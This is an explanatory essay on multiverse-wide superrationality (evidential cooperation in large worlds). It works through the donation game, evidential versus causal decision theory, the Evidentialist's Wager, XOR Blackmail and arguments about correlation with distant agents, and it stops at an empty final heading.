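# Three wagers for multiverse-wide superrationality

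## What is multiverse-wide superrationality, and which assumptions does it need?

*Three wagers for multiverse-wide superrationality* is a short blog post by Johannes Treutlein, published on 31 March 2018 on Caspar Oesterheld's blog, *The Universe from an Intentional Stance*. It builds on a long paper Oesterheld released in August 2017. Multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR) is the idea that people on Earth have reason to serve the goals of beings in unreachable parts of the universe. Beings who reason alike tend to make similar decisions, so a decision to help strangers is evidence that similar strangers are deciding to help too.

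Treutlein offers three wagers for the hypothesis that MSR has "action-guiding implications", meaning that it should change what people do with their money and effort. This was an open question even among sympathisers. Lukas Gloor, who had introduced the idea to a wider audience on the blog of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that works on reducing suffering, wrote in CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1* that it was "far from clear whether MSR works at all" in this sense.

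### The donation game

The reasoning starts from a game that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter played with his friends and described in *Scientific American* in 1983. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* uses a simplified version, in which twenty people receive the same letter. Each answers either C (cooperate), which adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other nineteen, or D (defect), which adds $5 to their own. They play once, cannot communicate, and care only about their own bank balances. They also learn from the letter that Hofstadter chose them because they think alike about such problems.

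If all twenty players cooperate, each gets 19 × $2 = $38. If all defect, each gets $5. A lone defector among cooperators gets the most, $43, and a lone cooperator among defectors gets nothing. Defecting looks obviously right to each player, because it earns $5 more than cooperating whatever the other nineteen choose. But if all twenty reason this way, each gets $5 instead of $38.

Whether the advice is good depends on which decision theory you use. Under causal decision theory (CDT), you should choose the act that you expect to cause the best results. Your letter has no effect on anybody else's, so you defect. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you should choose the act with the best expected results, given that you choose it. The others think as you do, so if you write C, you should expect more of them to have written C too. Each extra cooperator is worth $2 to you and defecting is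 worth $5, so cooperating is better if your own C raises the number of other cooperators you expect by more than 2.5. With nineteen other people, that means the probability you assign to each of them cooperating must rise by about 13 percentage points on average.

Oesterheld illustrates the intuition with an extreme case in which the other nineteen players are exact copies of you, in exactly the same situation, with deterministic brains. You still have no influence on them, and D still beats C against any fixed set of answers. But you and your copies cannot write different letters, so the only possible outcomes are $38 each if everyone writes C and $5 each if everyone writes D. If the copies differ slightly, for example because one has forgotten a childhood memory or another reads the letter in a different typeface, the correlation between the choices weakens gradually. Correlation here means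 that learning what one agent does should change what you believe about another, so the concept applies even to a game played only once.

Hofstadter called cooperation on these grounds superrationality. He compared it to schoolchildren dividing 507 by 13, who work out the answer rather than choose it and can be fairly sure that other careful children will get the same one. To his disappointment, fourteen of his friends defected and six cooperated. Some of the six cooperated for reasons that did not support the theory. One flipped a coin, and another did not want to go on record in an international journal as a defector.

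The argument can also fail without any change in how the participants reason, if you have other evidence about what they will do. In another of Oesterheld's variants, you take your postcard to the post office, where a clerk with an almost flawless record of predicting these games tells you that eighteen of the other nineteen participants will defect. Your own choice now gives you almost no further evidence about theirs, so the evidential case for cooperating disappears. People on Earth often have similar evidence from one another's reputations and past behaviour, and they can also reward and retaliate. For these reasons, Oesterheld doubts that superrationality matters much between them. We have no such evidence about a civilization whose light will never reach us.

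### Trading with strangers out of reach

Imagine that you care only about reducing suffering, and that you live somewhere with very little of it left. With your next bit of effort, you could do 1 more unit of good by your own values, or 100 units by the values of agents elsewhere who also care about other things, say by helping to build a happy society that makes interesting art and does science. Someone far away has the reverse problem. She cares about art and about how interesting the world is, and her world is already full of interesting things. It also contains wars, blood sports and miserable wild animals, and she could relieve a good deal of that suffering while giving up little of what she values.

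The two of you will never communicate. But if you reason alike, your decision to help is evidence that she helps too, and you gain much more from her help, which requires little of her, than you gave up. These are gains from trade, the extra value each party gets by its own standards when all serve a shared compromise. Here they arise without an explicit agreement or any way to enforce one.

Oesterheld puts a simple calculation behind the example. Take n agents whose choices are perfectly correlated. Each can either produce a benefit b_own for its own goals or produce a benefit b_other for each of k random members of the group. If you serve yourself, everyone does, and you end up with b_own. If you help others, everyone does that instead. There are then n acts of help in the world, each with a chance of k/n of including you, so you can expect

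n × (k/n) × b_other = k × b_other.

Helping is therefore the better choice exactly when k × b_other > b_own. The size of the group cancels out. With k = 1, the rule is to help a stranger whenever you can do even slightly more for the stranger's goals than for your own, which gives your own goals no special weight. For the suffering reducer, the comparison is 100 against 1.

Much of this startling result comes from the assumptions behind it. The calculation requires perfect correlation among agents who all face the same decision and stand to gain equally from what happens elsewhere. Their goals must be neutral to one another, so that helping one agent neither advances nor damages what another wants. The calculation also needs a common unit for comparing benefits between agents, which is notoriously hard to define. And k includes only beneficiaries inside the correlated group, because helping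 agents who would never cooperate brings no help in return. Oesterheld calls the assumptions unrealistic and offers the calculation as an illustration.

For more complicated cases, Oesterheld proposes that all the cooperators adopt one compromise goal, a weighted sum of everybody's goals, and pursue it wherever they are. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) shows that they must all maximize the same weighted sum to reach an outcome where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Choosing the weights is a bargaining problem in which the bargainers never meet. Oesterheld's practical advice is to encourage ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection, and to make sure that our descendants, including any superintelligent AI, reason well about decision theory.

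### Three assumptions and a bet

Three things have to be true for any of this to bind you.

The universe must be large, meaning that it contains very many agents who reason like you. A single, spatially infinite universe would be enough, so the argument doesn't require a multiverse. Oesterheld cites the cosmologist Max Tegmark's 2003 judgment that this is the simplest and most popular model. A universe that repeatedly expands and collapses would also be enough, as would the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics.

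Multiverse-wide superrationality assumes that an acausal decision theory is right, meaning one that counts non-causal links between your choice and the choices of others. EDT is the classic example and functional decision theory a newer one, and Oesterheld takes no side between them. CDT is not enough, though it can support cooperation in some cases. If a follower of CDT learns that a machine will copy her atom by atom tonight and that she will play the donation game against the copies tomorrow, she will try to bind herself this evening to cooperate, because a commitment made before the copying affects what the copies do. But no such commitment can affect a civilization that arose independently of her, so CDT gives her no reason of this kind to help distant strangers. CDT has the larger following, as MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues note in *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021).

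Finally, your choice must correlate with the choices of agents whose values differ from yours. If it correlated only with near-copies who want what you want, you would have nobody to trade with, since they would already be working for your goals. Oesterheld argues that how an agent decides is separate from what it wants. Twenty pure sadists playing the donation game for hours of torture instead of dollars would have the same reason to cooperate as anyone else. Similarly, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik agree that non-causal considerations matter in decision theory but hold quite different values. This makes it plausible that some correlated agents want different things than you do. It is harder to say how many there are and how strong the correlation is.

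A reader could reasonably doubt any of the three assumptions, and a wager is most relevant to such a reader. Suppose you are the suffering reducer in the idealized example, and your credence that all three hold, meaning the probability you assign to it, is only 10%. Serving your own goals yields 1 unit whether the assumptions hold or not. Helping others yields 100 units if they hold and nothing if they fail, so its expected value is 0.1 × 100 = 10. Helping is therefore the better choice, even though you think there is a 90% chance that it will bring you nothing. The stakes, meaning how much better one option is than the other if a given hypothesis is true, are 99 units if the assumptions hold and 1 unit if they fail.

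A wager argues that you should act as if a hypothesis were true, even when your credence in it is low, because the stakes are much higher if it is true. In the example, any credence above 1% is enough. If the strangers stood to gain only 5 units, you would need more than 20%, so the wager depends on how much higher the stakes are. Treutlein later described the post as containing a simple model with variables for the correlations, the gains from trade and the number of cooperators, which are the quantities needed to work this out. Averaging over rival theories of rational choice is more contentious than averaging over theories about the size of the universe, which is ordinary expected-value reasoning.

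### Whose values the argument reaches

A wager can only persuade an agent that has something at stake, so Oesterheld asks what an agent must value in order to take part. The first requirement is that it care to some extent about the state of the world, not only about its own actions or state of mind. This requirement is broadly consequentialist, but loose enough that people who reject consequentialism can meet it. In a survey of philosophers that Oesterheld cites, only 23.6% called themselves consequentialists, while 44.1% chose deontology or virtue ethics. But a person who would never push a man off a bridge to save five others may well think it good if there is less torture in the universe, which is enough to meet the requirement.

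The agent must also care about what happens in places it will never see. This probably excludes more people than the first condition does. Most of us would wade into a pond to save a drowning child but give rather little to help children on another continent, let alone those in another galaxy. The natural audience for the three wagers is therefore the fairly small group of altruists who think that suffering or happiness counts the same wherever it occurs.

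For a trade to be possible, cooperators also need a rough idea of one another's values and some power to advance them. Oesterheld imagines a species, the Namuhs, who study decision theory closely but care only about Namuhs. Their bodies could not exist under our laws of physics, so we can do nothing for them. We could also do little for a civilization of mathematicians so gifted that they will find every interesting theorem before we do. Finally, the compromise has to leave a surplus. If a queen wants only paperclips, a king wants only staples, and each has a hundred tons of steel, they gain nothing by cooperating, because every ton that one spends on the other's project is a ton lost to their own.

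In multiverse-wide superrationality, you help whomever you are well placed to help, and expect that those well placed to help you will reason the same way, so the agents you help need not be able to help you.

### Where the idea stands

Since 2018, writers have mostly switched to the name evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL. Treutlein's 2023 paper uses the new term throughout and gives the old one in a footnote. Some of the early research took place at CLR and its predecessor, the Foundational Research Institute. CLR's *Overview* lists new work as late as 2025, but it carries a notice that ECL is "not currently one of our research priorities".

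Some of the people involved have continued with broader work. On Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects, Chi Nguyen sought money for a team with Oesterheld and Emery Cooper to work on how AI systems reason about decision theory and acausal cooperation. They planned to house the funded part at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The donations on Nguyen's account came to $80,050. Thomas Larsen, one of the donors, thought highly of the team but considered it somewhat likely to make no progress, and was unsure whether progress would do more good than harm. Nguyen later reported that the team had settled on measuring and improving how well language models handle conceptual questions, partly in the hope of using the models as assistants for acausal research.

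## Why act as if the universe is large and acausal decision theory is right?

Anyone betting on multiverse-wide superrationality has to consider the size of the universe and the right decision theory together, because the stakes are high only if the universe is large and acausal decision theory is right. Under CDT, a larger universe doesn't raise the stakes, because you can't affect any more of it. Under EDT, the stakes grow with the number of agents who reason like you, but a small universe may contain few or none.

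Suppose you give a 1% chance to the universe being large and a 1% chance to an acausal decision theory being right. You treat the two as independent, since it is hard to see why the geometry of space should bear on what makes a choice rational. You can either cooperate and lose 1 unit of value where you are, or refuse. In a large universe, a billion copies of you face the same choice, and each copy that cooperates produces 1 unit of something you value. Each cell below shows the probability of one combination of universe size and decision theory, multiplied by the stakes if that combination holds.

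| | An acausal theory is right (1%) | CDT is right (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Large universe (1%) | 0.0001 × 1,000,000,000 = 100,000 for cooperating | 0.0099 × 1 = 0.0099 for refusing |
| Small universe (99%) | 0.0099 × 1 = 0.0099 for refusing | 0.9801 × 1 = 0.9801 for refusing |

The three cells that favour refusing add up to just under 1 unit, against 100,000 for cooperating. Yet the case for cooperating depends on a combination you consider 99.99% likely to be false. About 10,000 copies would be enough to make the two sides equal.

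Two of Treutlein's three wagers can naturally be read as each using one part of this table. A reader who accepts EDT but doubts that the universe is large needs only the left-hand column, where 1% of a billion units outweighs 99% of one unit. A reader who accepts that the universe is large but leans towards CDT needs only the top row, where the numbers are the same. Each wager takes for granted the assumption that the other supports.

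The wager matters only when EDT and CDT rank the options differently, because high stakes alone do not change a decision. Suppose a doctor can give her one dose of a drug to a patient it would save or to a patient it would barely help. If EDT is right and the universe is large, her choice is evidence about what a vast number of similar doctors do, so the stakes are far higher. But she should treat the first patient under both theories. One case where the theories differ is whether to help distant strangers when doing so sets back your own goals.

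### How likely is a large universe?

Oesterheld argues that even someone who is only 50% confident that other civilizations exist should act mostly as if the universe is large, because her decisions matter much more if many other agents' decisions are correlated with hers.

He notes that this does not work for every set of values. An average utilitarian, who cares about the average welfare of everyone in existence, may have reason to bet the other way. If ours is the only civilization, an improvement here could raise the average noticeably. In a vast universe, even the combined effect of everyone who reasons like you might barely change the average, because far more people don't reason that way.

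For most other people, the credence need not be nearly as low as 1%. Besides the infinite and cyclic models, Oesterheld cites eternal inflation, a popular theory in which there are many universes with different particles, physical constants and even numbers of dimensions. In informal polls, between 10% and 50% of physicists support the many-worlds interpretation. He also mentions modal realism, the view that every possible world exists just as ours does. It implies more agents than any other hypothesis, but it is a poor bet because if everything happens in some world whatever you do, no act seems better than another.

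It is less obvious how anyone should assess a theory about places that nobody can observe. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, argue that ordinary Bayesian updating is enough, provided that the theory yields probabilities for what you should expect to see. Their rule is to reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers, across all the universes the theory allows, who share your exact state of mind. In their example, a theory gives probability 1/3 to a universe with one such observer, who is about to have a heart attack. It gives 2/3 to a universe with two, one of whom is about to have one. Your own risk is then

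(1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1) ÷ (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2) = 60%.

This rule gives extra weight to universes with more observers in your state of mind. If a single theory allows a 1% chance of a universe with a billion such observers and a 99% chance of a universe with only one, the rule implies that you should be almost certain you live in the crowded universe. You then hardly need a wager to act as if you do.

Azhar and colleagues, however, don't give a theory more prior credence than its rivals for predicting more observers. If they did, anyone could make a pet theory more credible by adding a huge population to it. The wager respects this restriction because it multiplies the stakes by the number of agents without changing the credence. A sceptic may reply that the pet theory could still determine our decisions by raising the stakes, even if its probability is tiny. This worry is known as Pascal's mugging.

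Not all physicists accept the rule. James Hartle and Mark Srednicki hold that your data show only that such data occur at least once somewhere. Any two theories that guarantee at least one occurrence then fit the evidence equally well, and in a big enough universe almost any data are guaranteed to occur. Azhar and colleagues answer with a textbook problem. One urn holds 2 white balls and 8 black ones, another holds 8 white and 2 black, and you draw a white ball from an urn picked at random. The chance that you have the first urn falls from 1/2 to 1/5. If you used only the fact that your urn contains at least one white ball, the chance would stay at 1/2. So on their view, observations can count against a theory of a very large universe if the theory makes what we see untypical.

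They concede that no procedure is yet generally accepted, and they leave aside universes of infinite volume, where even defining the probabilities is an unsolved problem. So nobody can assign a precise probability to the first assumption. But the wager only needs the probability not to be minute, and a hypothesis that several mainstream theories imply surely deserves more than a minute credence.

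### The Evidentialist's Wager

*The Evidentialist's Wager*, which MacAskill and colleagues published in the *Journal of Philosophy*, gives the fullest argument for betting on a theory of rational choice. Oesterheld and Treutlein, who had each discovered the argument independently, are co-authors.

Their main example, Moral Newcomb, is an altruistic version of Newcomb's problem. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains either ten doses or none. You can take only box B (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already guessed what you will do, and she put ten doses in box B only if she expected you to one-box.

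Under CDT, you should take both. The contents of box B are settled, so box A saves one extra life either way. Under EDT, you compare how many lives you should expect to save given each choice:

- One box: 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 0 = 9.9 lives
- Both boxes: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1 lives

The stakes are therefore 8.8 lives if EDT is right and 1 life if CDT is right.

Now suppose that your credence is 1% in EDT and 99% in CDT. One way to hedge is to maximize meta expected value, which is the average of an option's value under each theory, weighted by your credences. One-boxing gains 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 from EDT and loses 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 from CDT, so maximizing it means taking both boxes. To reverse this, the stakes for EDT would have to be more than 0.99 ÷ 0.088 = 11.25 times as large.

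Correlated agents can do that. If other people face the same kind of problem, your one-boxing is evidence that they one-box too, and an altruist cares about the lives they save. Even a very weak correlation can be enough. Suppose each of them is only 1 percentage point likelier to one-box if you do. Each who one-boxes saves 8.8 more lives in expectation, so each agent adds 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives to the stakes. You need a total of 11.25 × 8.8 = 99 lives, and your own boxes account for 8.8 of them. The remaining 90.2 require 90.2 ÷ 0.088 = 1,025 agents. With exactly that many, the two options are equally good, and with more, one-boxing is better.

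MacAskill and colleagues compare this with Nick Bostrom's estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10^16 future lives of normal length. This version of the wager therefore doesn't need distant galaxies, if enough of our descendants face problems of this kind and reason about them somewhat as we do. It doesn't depend on the 1% figure either. With a credence in EDT of one in a million, the same calculation requires about 11.4 million agents, still a tiny fraction of Bostrom's estimate.

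Extending the argument to multiverse-wide superrationality requires an extra step. In Moral Newcomb, the correlated agents all save lives, which an altruist values wherever it happens. But distant agents with different goals raise your stakes only if their cooperation also serves your values.

### Should you hedge between decision theories?

This assumes that a person who is unsure which decision theory is correct should weigh the theories against each other rather than simply do what the correct one prescribes. MacAskill and colleagues defend the assumption with two cases. In both, box B holds $1 million only if a 99% reliable predictor expected you to take it alone.

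In Almost Equal Amounts, box A contains $980,000. The options tie at $990,000 each under EDT, but taking both boxes is better by $980,000 under CDT, so even someone who is 90% confident in EDT should take both. In Empty Box, box A contains nothing. The options tie under CDT, but taking box B alone is better by $980,000 under EDT, so even someone who is 90% confident in CDT should take only box B. Neither theory alone supports both choices, since each ranks the options equally in one of the cases.

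Letting a theory you think 99% likely to be false overrule the one you believe goes much further than using it to break ties. Another pair of cases comes closer to this. In the first, a transparent box holds a stick of gum, and an opaque one holds a million doses of the cure if the predictor expected you to leave the gum. Leaving it seems wise, whatever your favourite theory. In the second, the transparent box holds a million doses, and the opaque one holds a million doses plus the gum if the predictor expected you to take the opaque box alone. Here it seems reckless not to take both. But in both cases EDT favours taking only the opaque box and CDT favours taking both, so nobody who always follows the same theory can agree with both intuitions. MacAskill and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people were more likely to one-box when the stakes were higher for EDT. This is evidence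 about how people think more than about how they should think, but decision theorists routinely appeal to such intuitions when they argue for CDT or EDT.

Another argument concerns the value of information. Suppose a time machine delivers a book from the year 10,000 that proves to everybody's satisfaction which decision theory is correct, and reading it costs $5. With lives at stake in Moral Newcomb, it would seem irresponsible not to pay. But if you ought simply to do what the correct theory prescribes, you should keep the $5, because the book would only tell you to do what you ought to do anyway.

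But a rule for weighing decision theories is itself a theory, and you could be wrong about it too. One rival to hedging is My Favourite Theory, the rule that you should follow whichever decision theory you find most credible. Under this rule, a person who is 99% confident in CDT takes both boxes however many correlated agents exist. If you are unsure whether to hedge or to follow your favourite, you need a third-order theory to decide, then a fourth, and so on without end. Hedging between the two doesn't solve this, because it assumes at the next level that hedging is the right response to uncertainty, which is what you were unsure about.

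MacAskill and colleagues call this a major challenge and do not solve it. They conclude only that if you ought to hedge, you should generally do what EDT recommends. But My Favourite Theory also has serious problems. In Empty Box, it leaves someone who is 90% confident in CDT indifferent to a choice that, given her own beliefs, can only help. It would also let a shift in credence from 49% to 51% reverse a decision about a million lives, regardless of what she loses if she is wrong. Hedging seems more plausible, but a convinced opponent can reject that judgement without contradicting herself.

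### Do the two theories share a scale?

To say that the stakes are higher for EDT, you must compare a unit of value under one theory with a unit under the other. Such comparisons are notoriously difficult between moral theories. For example, if one theory counts lives and another forbids using people as means, neither specifies how many lives a violation is worth.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that decision theories are easier to compare, because they do not disagree about what is valuable. Both multiply the value V of each possible outcome O by a probability and add up the results. They differ only in which probability they use for an act A:

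- EDT: the sum of P(O given A) × V(O)
- CDT: the sum of P(if I did A, O would happen) × V(O)

An altruist who is sure that saved lives are what matters uses the same V for both, so a life counts the same in each sum.

You might object that the common scale for EDT and CDT unfairly favors EDT. A similar problem arises when comparing total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, with average utilitarianism. If we set their common scale so that a unit of welfare has the same value on both views in a world with one inhabitant, then in a world of n people, giving each person one more unit counts n times as much on the total view. The total view therefore wins nearly every dispute. Some philosophers take this as a reason to reject that way of comparing the two views, and the same objection may apply to the scale for EDT and CDT.

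The reply is that the average view never has the higher stakes on the one-person comparison, whereas CDT sometimes does on the common scale. MacAskill and colleagues construct a case with an evil twin, who decides as you do but wants the opposite, in which $10,000 is at stake under CDT and only $4,800 under EDT. They think such cases are rare, so in practice EDT would still dominate. But that would be due to a belief about the world, namely that there are many correlated agents. Someone who rejects that belief can use the same scale and side with CDT.

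A moderate disagreement about the scale would make little difference. If you count a life under CDT a thousand times as much as a life under EDT, the number of weakly correlated agents you need in Moral Newcomb rises from 1,025 to about 1.1 million.

### XOR Blackmail

Some critics would reject the wager at its first step by giving EDT zero credence. Their main example is XOR Blackmail, named after the logical term for "one or the other but not both".

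You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and highly accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how you would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. She sends the letter only if either you have no termites and will pay, or you have termites and will refuse. The letter arrives, and it explains all this.

Under EDT, you pay, because once you have the letter, paying is strong evidence that the house is sound and refusing is strong evidence of a million-dollar bill. But paying has no effect on whether the house has termites. Suppose that one house in a hundred is infested. People who always refuse lose an average of $10,000 to termites. People who always pay lose the same $10,000, but they also get the letter in the other 99 cases out of 100 and pay $1,000 each time, which raises their average loss to $10,990.

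This is a serious mark against EDT. But it would defeat the wager outright only if it pushed your credence in EDT to zero or extremely close to it, and even a strong intuition about one case rarely justifies such confidence. CDT also gives advice that many people find absurd, such as defecting against an exact copy of yourself.

Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, suggests a way to defend EDT itself. If someone predicts you by simulating you, you cannot know whether you are the real person or the simulation, since a simulation that knew what it was would be useless for the prediction. You therefore have to reason without assuming you are one or the other. This brings you closer to comparing general policies, and refusing is the better policy. The defence only works if the blackmailer uses a simulation, because a prediction based on your past behaviour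 gives you no reason to doubt that you are the real person.

A more robust answer is that the wager does not depend on EDT in particular. MacAskill and colleagues need only a theory whose recommendations sometimes differ from CDT's and, in some of those cases, take account of non-causal correlations between decision makers. Functional decision theory meets both conditions. Under this theory, you choose as if you were settling the output of the reasoning procedure you share with others, and you also refuse the blackmailer. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) separate the case against EDT from Newcomb's problem. They agree with David Lewis that EDT recommends an irrational policy of managing the news, but they deny that Newcomb's problem shows this, and they point out that functional decision theory gives the same recommendation as EDT there. A reader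 who gives up EDT because of XOR Blackmail can therefore still take the wager, though she may have to count fewer agents, because sharing a reasoning procedure is a stricter condition than providing evidence about one another.

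## Why assume that your choice correlates with many agents unlike you?

The first two wagers make your choice matter more, but they favour compromise only if your choice is also evidence about what agents with different goals do. If it is evidence only about exact copies of you, then when you compromise, your copies do too, but agents with different goals do nothing in return. You then lose more by compromising in a larger universe, because more copies of you make the same mistake.

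Oesterheld doubts that correlation stops at close copies. On the current understanding of decision theories, two followers of EDT can differ in their goals and in how they estimate probabilities. He concedes that it is hard to draw firm conclusions without an agreed formal account of how such agents should reason. A reader who thinks he is probably wrong may still have reason to act as if he were right.

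### A bet on wider correlation

Treutlein's remaining wager is most naturally read as a bet that your choice correlates with the choices of many agents unlike you. We can reconstruct it using only the three quantities that Treutlein later named when describing the post.

Suppose you give credence p to wide correlation and 1 − p to narrow correlation. If correlation is narrow, your choice is evidence only about n copies of you, who share your values. If it is wide, your choice is evidence about m agents who have thought about multiverse-wide superrationality, only a fraction q of whom share your values. One unit of value is what one agent achieves for your values by working on nothing else. When all m agents compromise, each set of values receives 1 + g times what its own supporters would have achieved alone, where g is the gain from trade.

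If the m agents all pursue their own goals, only the fraction q who share your goals work for you, and you get qm. If they all compromise, you get (1 + g)qm, or (1 + g)q per agent. Your n copies would produce n for you by pursuing your goals, but only (1 + g)qn if they alone followed the compromise.

| | Narrow correlation (credence 1 − p) | Wide correlation (credence p) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated agents pursue their own goals | n | qm |
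| Correlated agents compromise | (1 + g)qn | (1 + g)qm |

Compromise therefore gains you gqm under wide correlation and costs you n × [1 − (1 + g)q] under narrow correlation. It is the better bet when

p × g × q × m > (1 − p) × n × [1 − (1 + g)q].

Suppose you have 1% credence in wide correlation, the gain from trade is 10%, one agent in a hundred shares your values, and you have a million copies. Under narrow correlation, compromising reduces what each copy does for your values from 1 unit to 0.011, so you lose 989,000 units, or about 979,000 when weighted by your 99% credence in narrow correlation. Under wide correlation, each agent who compromises adds 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 units, or 0.00001 when weighted by your 1% credence. You therefore need about 98 billion agents to compromise under wide correlation to break even.

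This assumes that wide correlation, if it holds, is perfect, which is far too generous. If each of the m agents is instead only 1 percentage point more likely to compromise when you do, the correlation has strength r = 0.01. A simple way to account for this is to replace p with pr throughout, so a 1% credence in a correlation of strength 0.01 counts the same as a 0.01% credence in a perfect one. The number you need then rises to about 9.9 trillion.

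Merging the two numbers makes sense for a follower of EDT, because being unsure whether your choice is evidence about strangers just means that it is weak evidence about them. This holds as long as you give wide correlation some credence and do not expect correlations in the opposite direction to cancel it.

### Why the size of the universe drops out

Oesterheld gives an example in which the required numbers seem easy to reach. Suppose 99.99% of the agents in the multiverse do not correlate with you, but the remaining billion do, and each is 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate if you cooperate. You can then expect your cooperation to come with 10 million more cooperators. An increase of about that size is close to certain if the billion agents decide mostly independently of one another.

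But whether 10 million extra cooperators are enough depends on how many copies of you also give up their own projects. With the gain and the share of like-minded agents used above, the extra cooperators add 10,000 units to what you value. If more than about 10,100 copies give up their projects, you lose more than you gain. The example leaves out these copies, so we can't use it alone to assess the wager.

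A universe twice as large, with the same mix of civilizations, contains twice as many strangers and twice as many copies. Both sides of the inequality double, so the result depends on the ratio m/n and not on the universe's size. With perfect correlation, you need about 98,000 members of the wider group for every copy, and with the weak correlation, about 9.9 million. This is the weakest of the three wagers because the number of agents in a large universe can be a reason to act for someone who doubts that the universe is large, but not for someone who doubts that her choice correlates with strangers.

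The ratio could still be enormous, because an exact copy of you must share your genes, your upbringing and every conversation that led you to this question, whereas a stranger who has thought about superrationality needs only an interest in decision theory. A requirement of 9.9 million strangers for each exact copy might be modest if exact copies were the only alternative, but narrow correlation can also include people who aren't exact copies. The same loss occurs with anyone who decides as you do and shares your values, including the many people who merely resemble you. The more such people there are among the agents who correlate with you, the worse the bet becomes.

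### What makes two choices correlate?

People are often good at judging which decisions are correlated. In one of Oesterheld's examples, Anna injures her right arm, bandages it with her left hand and calls a doctor. When Bob later injures his left arm, we expect him to bandage that arm, not the right one, because we understand Anna's reason and apply it to Bob.

Oesterheld nonetheless suspects that no simple general principle lies behind such judgements. He compares the problem to applying Kant's categorical imperative, where you must first decide which maxim, or general rule, your act expresses. For example, a player called Dennis might want the rational policy in the donation game to be "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". His reasons for exempting himself don't give anyone else a reason to exempt him. If anything, his reasoning is evidence that a player called Dana is exempting herself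 in the same way.

Oesterheld offers one rule: acting for a particular reason gives you no evidence about agents who do not care about that reason. If you play the donation game with nineteen people who make fun of superrationality, your superrational cooperation is no evidence that they will cooperate. The rule also limits who counts towards m. If you compromise only because a wager persuaded you, your choice is evidence mainly about agents whom a similar argument would persuade, and they may be far fewer than all those who have considered the subject.

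It is also unclear how to measure similarity between agents who are not identical. Commenters raised this problem on Treutlein's *Request for input on multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR)* (2018). One pointed out that if you always cooperate, your choices match those of a program that cooperates no matter what, yet you would do better to defect against it. The commenter wanted a measure on which a trivial difference between two algorithms would make only a trivial difference to cooperation, and thought nobody knew how to construct one. Someone replied by imagining an oracle that knows which combinations of outputs are possible for two fully specified algorithms in given situations. The algorithms would always turn out to be either logically identical or not, so partial correlation could come only from our ignorance of the details. The replier conceded that this might mean "humans never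 correlate with anything".

Observing agents does little to show whether their choices correlate. Oesterheld points out that if you watched two similar agents make the same choice again and again, you would find no statistical correlation, because neither choice ever varied.

There may not even be a fact about what an agent's choice indicates. Suppose Alice wonders how Bob would respond if she committed herself to cooperating. She judges that he would respond badly, so she makes no commitment. Bob considers the same possibility and judges that he would have reciprocated. Nothing that happens later corrects Alice, because she never makes the commitment. Two agents could agree about everything they observe and still disagree about what each choice would indicate. The gains from cooperation might lead capable agents to judge such questions in the same way, but it is hard to be confident of this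 for civilizations that never interact.

Treutlein's 2023 model leaves the same question open. It uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's concept of a dependency equilibrium, which is a set of beliefs about what everyone does, in which each agent's action has the best expected outcome given that the agent takes it. Mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is one example. Treutlein proves that any outcome at least as good for every kind of agent as purely selfish behaviour is also a dependency equilibrium. But purely selfish behaviour is one too, and it is the only one if the agents' decisions are independent of each other. The proof shows that cooperation can be rational for agents with suitable beliefs, but Treutlein deliberately leaves aside how to evaluate whether decisions depend on one another.

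You also can't always estimate the correlation before you choose. To predict what a similar agent would do, you have to think about an agent who is trying to predict you, and your own commitments may affect what you should conclude. In a comment on an earlier draft of Treutlein's paper, the researcher Max Daniel connected this problem with his doubts that the idea has practical implications for humans.

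Followers of functional decision theory face a further difficulty. *ECL potential objections and FAQ*, which defends the idea, acknowledges that the theory has no clear formalization, and that it is therefore unclear whether the logical link between full copies extends to near-copies. Real agents have to approximate the ideal calculation, and two civilizations are unlikely to choose the same approximations or simplify the world in the same way. If the link requires an identical procedure, it may connect you only with exact copies. A reader who turned to functional decision theory because of XOR Blackmail may then find that r is zero for everyone she could trade with, which no number of strangers can make up for. She would need at least some credence in EDT, or in a version of functional decision theory that tolerates differences in procedure.

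### Do agents who decide alike want the same things?

The argument for wide correlation treats how an agent decides as separate from what it wants. In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, Jim Buhler denies that the two are separate in practice. He accepts that humans should, in theory, cooperate with distant agents, but argues that this gives them no good reason to change their priorities. Buhler wrote the essay in June 2023 and later posted it with a warning that it might not reflect his current views.

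Buhler argues that two agents' choices correlate only if they share a decision theory, process information in similar ways and have encountered compatible evidence. The most likely explanation for so much similarity is a common origin, such as shared genes or experiences, just as two animals that look and behave alike are usually related. But a common origin also shapes values, so an agent's correlation with you is evidence that it shares your values.

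Buhler asks us to imagine Alice after lunch, playing a single prisoner's dilemma either against herself from before lunch or against a random superrationalist from elsewhere in the multiverse. Her earlier self's choice is surely more likely to match hers. This is convincing about any two individuals, but the wager adds up weak correlations with a great many strangers. Buhler assumes for simplicity that two decisions either correlate or do not, so the comparison does not show how much the weak correlations are worth together.

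The essay also stresses that correlation is fragile. Alice might respond differently to the same argument depending on her mood or who presents it. On an ambitious day, Buhler would look carefully for reasons to think that an opponent's decision was linked to his own, but on other days he would assume no link and defect. So two people can both accept superrationality and still defect against each other.

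But fragility alone should break correlations with people like you as well as with strangers, which would reduce both n and m and might leave their ratio unchanged. The argument from common origin is more damaging because it gives a reason to expect the surviving correlations to be mostly with agents who share your values. It doesn't show that all of them are, and the wager can still hold despite a strong tendency in that direction if there are enough strangers.

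### How quickly do the gains from trade shrink?

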